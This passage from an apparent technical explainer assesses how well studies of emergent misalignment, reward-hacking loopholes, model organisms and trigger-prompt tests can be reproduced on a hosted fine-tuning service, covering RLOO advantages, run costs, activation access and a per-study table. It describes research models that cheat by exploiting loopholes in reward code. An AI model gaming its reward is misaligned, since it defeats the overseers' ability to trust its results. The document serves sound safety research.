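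The study uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which sets a rollout's advantage to its reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failed answer has an advantage of 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. The researcher's script can calculate these advantages and pass them to the built-in importance-sampling loss, so the method needs no custom loss. The loophole is also in the researcher's own reward code or prompts.

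Training one clean model and two loophole models for each of the two tasks would take six runs. At about $120 per 100-step run on Qwen3-8B, these would cost about $720, or $2,160 with three seeds. A reward model would add hosting costs, and the coding tasks need a sandbox to run the tests. The paper's detection method measures how much reasoning a model uses. A hosted sampler can support this kind of measurement because the script can cut a chain of thought short and sample an answer from that point.

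Trainer-sampler mismatch could affect which models count as cheaters. The definition depends on earning more reward than the clean model, so if a numerical problem lowered the clean model's reward, a loophole model could exceed it without exploiting anything. An experiment on a hosted service therefore needs the tests with the loophole removed and several seeds for the clean model.

### Experiments on activations

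Hosted training covers only the first part of an interpretability study. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on different harmful data. For each adapter, the researchers found the direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then ranked the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to that direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five in every fine-tuned model.

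Tinker could train such adapters on another small model, but it can't show what any attention head computes. The researcher would need their own GPU for that. With a model this small, the same GPU could also do the training, so a hosted service would save little.

The same problem applies to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. The researchers made 20 of them by training models on synthetic documents containing false facts, a form of SFT that a hosted service can run. The other 13 came from other groups' published model organisms or methods. All seven base models had at most 32 billion parameters, so each should fit on one H100 for inspection.

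A related study, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), needed activations only from the base model. It used the activations at the last token of each prompt to measure how far test prompts lay from the training data. Across twelve settings, models misbehaved more on prompts closer to the training data. A researcher could therefore measure the distances on a rented GPU, then use a hosted service to train the model and generate the answers, without having to download the adapter.

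Researchers can also study the adapter's weights instead of activations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared the adapter's A and B matrices at successive checkpoints. Anyone can make that comparison on a laptop with adapters exported from Tinker. But one of the study's two set-ups uses a rank of 1 and an α of 256, and Tinker has no setting for α.

### Fit by study

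| Study | What transfers | What does not | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All training on open-weight models, which ran on Tinker | Repeating it on most of the same models | Tinker retired them or scheduled their retirement |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | SFT, both seeds, frequent checkpoints | The two models with a consistent effect; GPT-4o | Retirements; closed weights |
| Domingues and colleagues | SFT, controls and generated answers for two models | Exact adapter scale; at least two of the models | No α setting; retirements |
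| Askin and colleagues | SFT, realignment, on-policy distillation | Full-vocabulary distillation; training from scratch; the original models on Tinker | Limited logprobs; services start from existing models; model line-up |
| Tagade and colleagues | Both kinds of training and the sampling between them | Merging between stages on Tinker; GPT-4.1 | No checkpoint upload; closed weights |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Mixed data, two-stage SFT, tests with trigger prompts | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Closed weights |
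| *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* | The LoRA runs | Full-parameter runs on Tinker; activation measurements | LoRA-only service; no access to activations |
| *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* | RLOO, loopholes, tests for cheating | Exact numerical behaviour | The provider controls the trainer and sampler |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Training the adapters | Ranking attention heads | No access to activations |
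| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Training the model organisms | Comparing activations | No access to activations |
| *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* | Training and generated answers | Measuring distances between prompts | Needs the base model's activations |
| *An Emergent Mirage* | SFT and exported adapter matrices | Exact rank-1 set-up on Tinker | No α setting |
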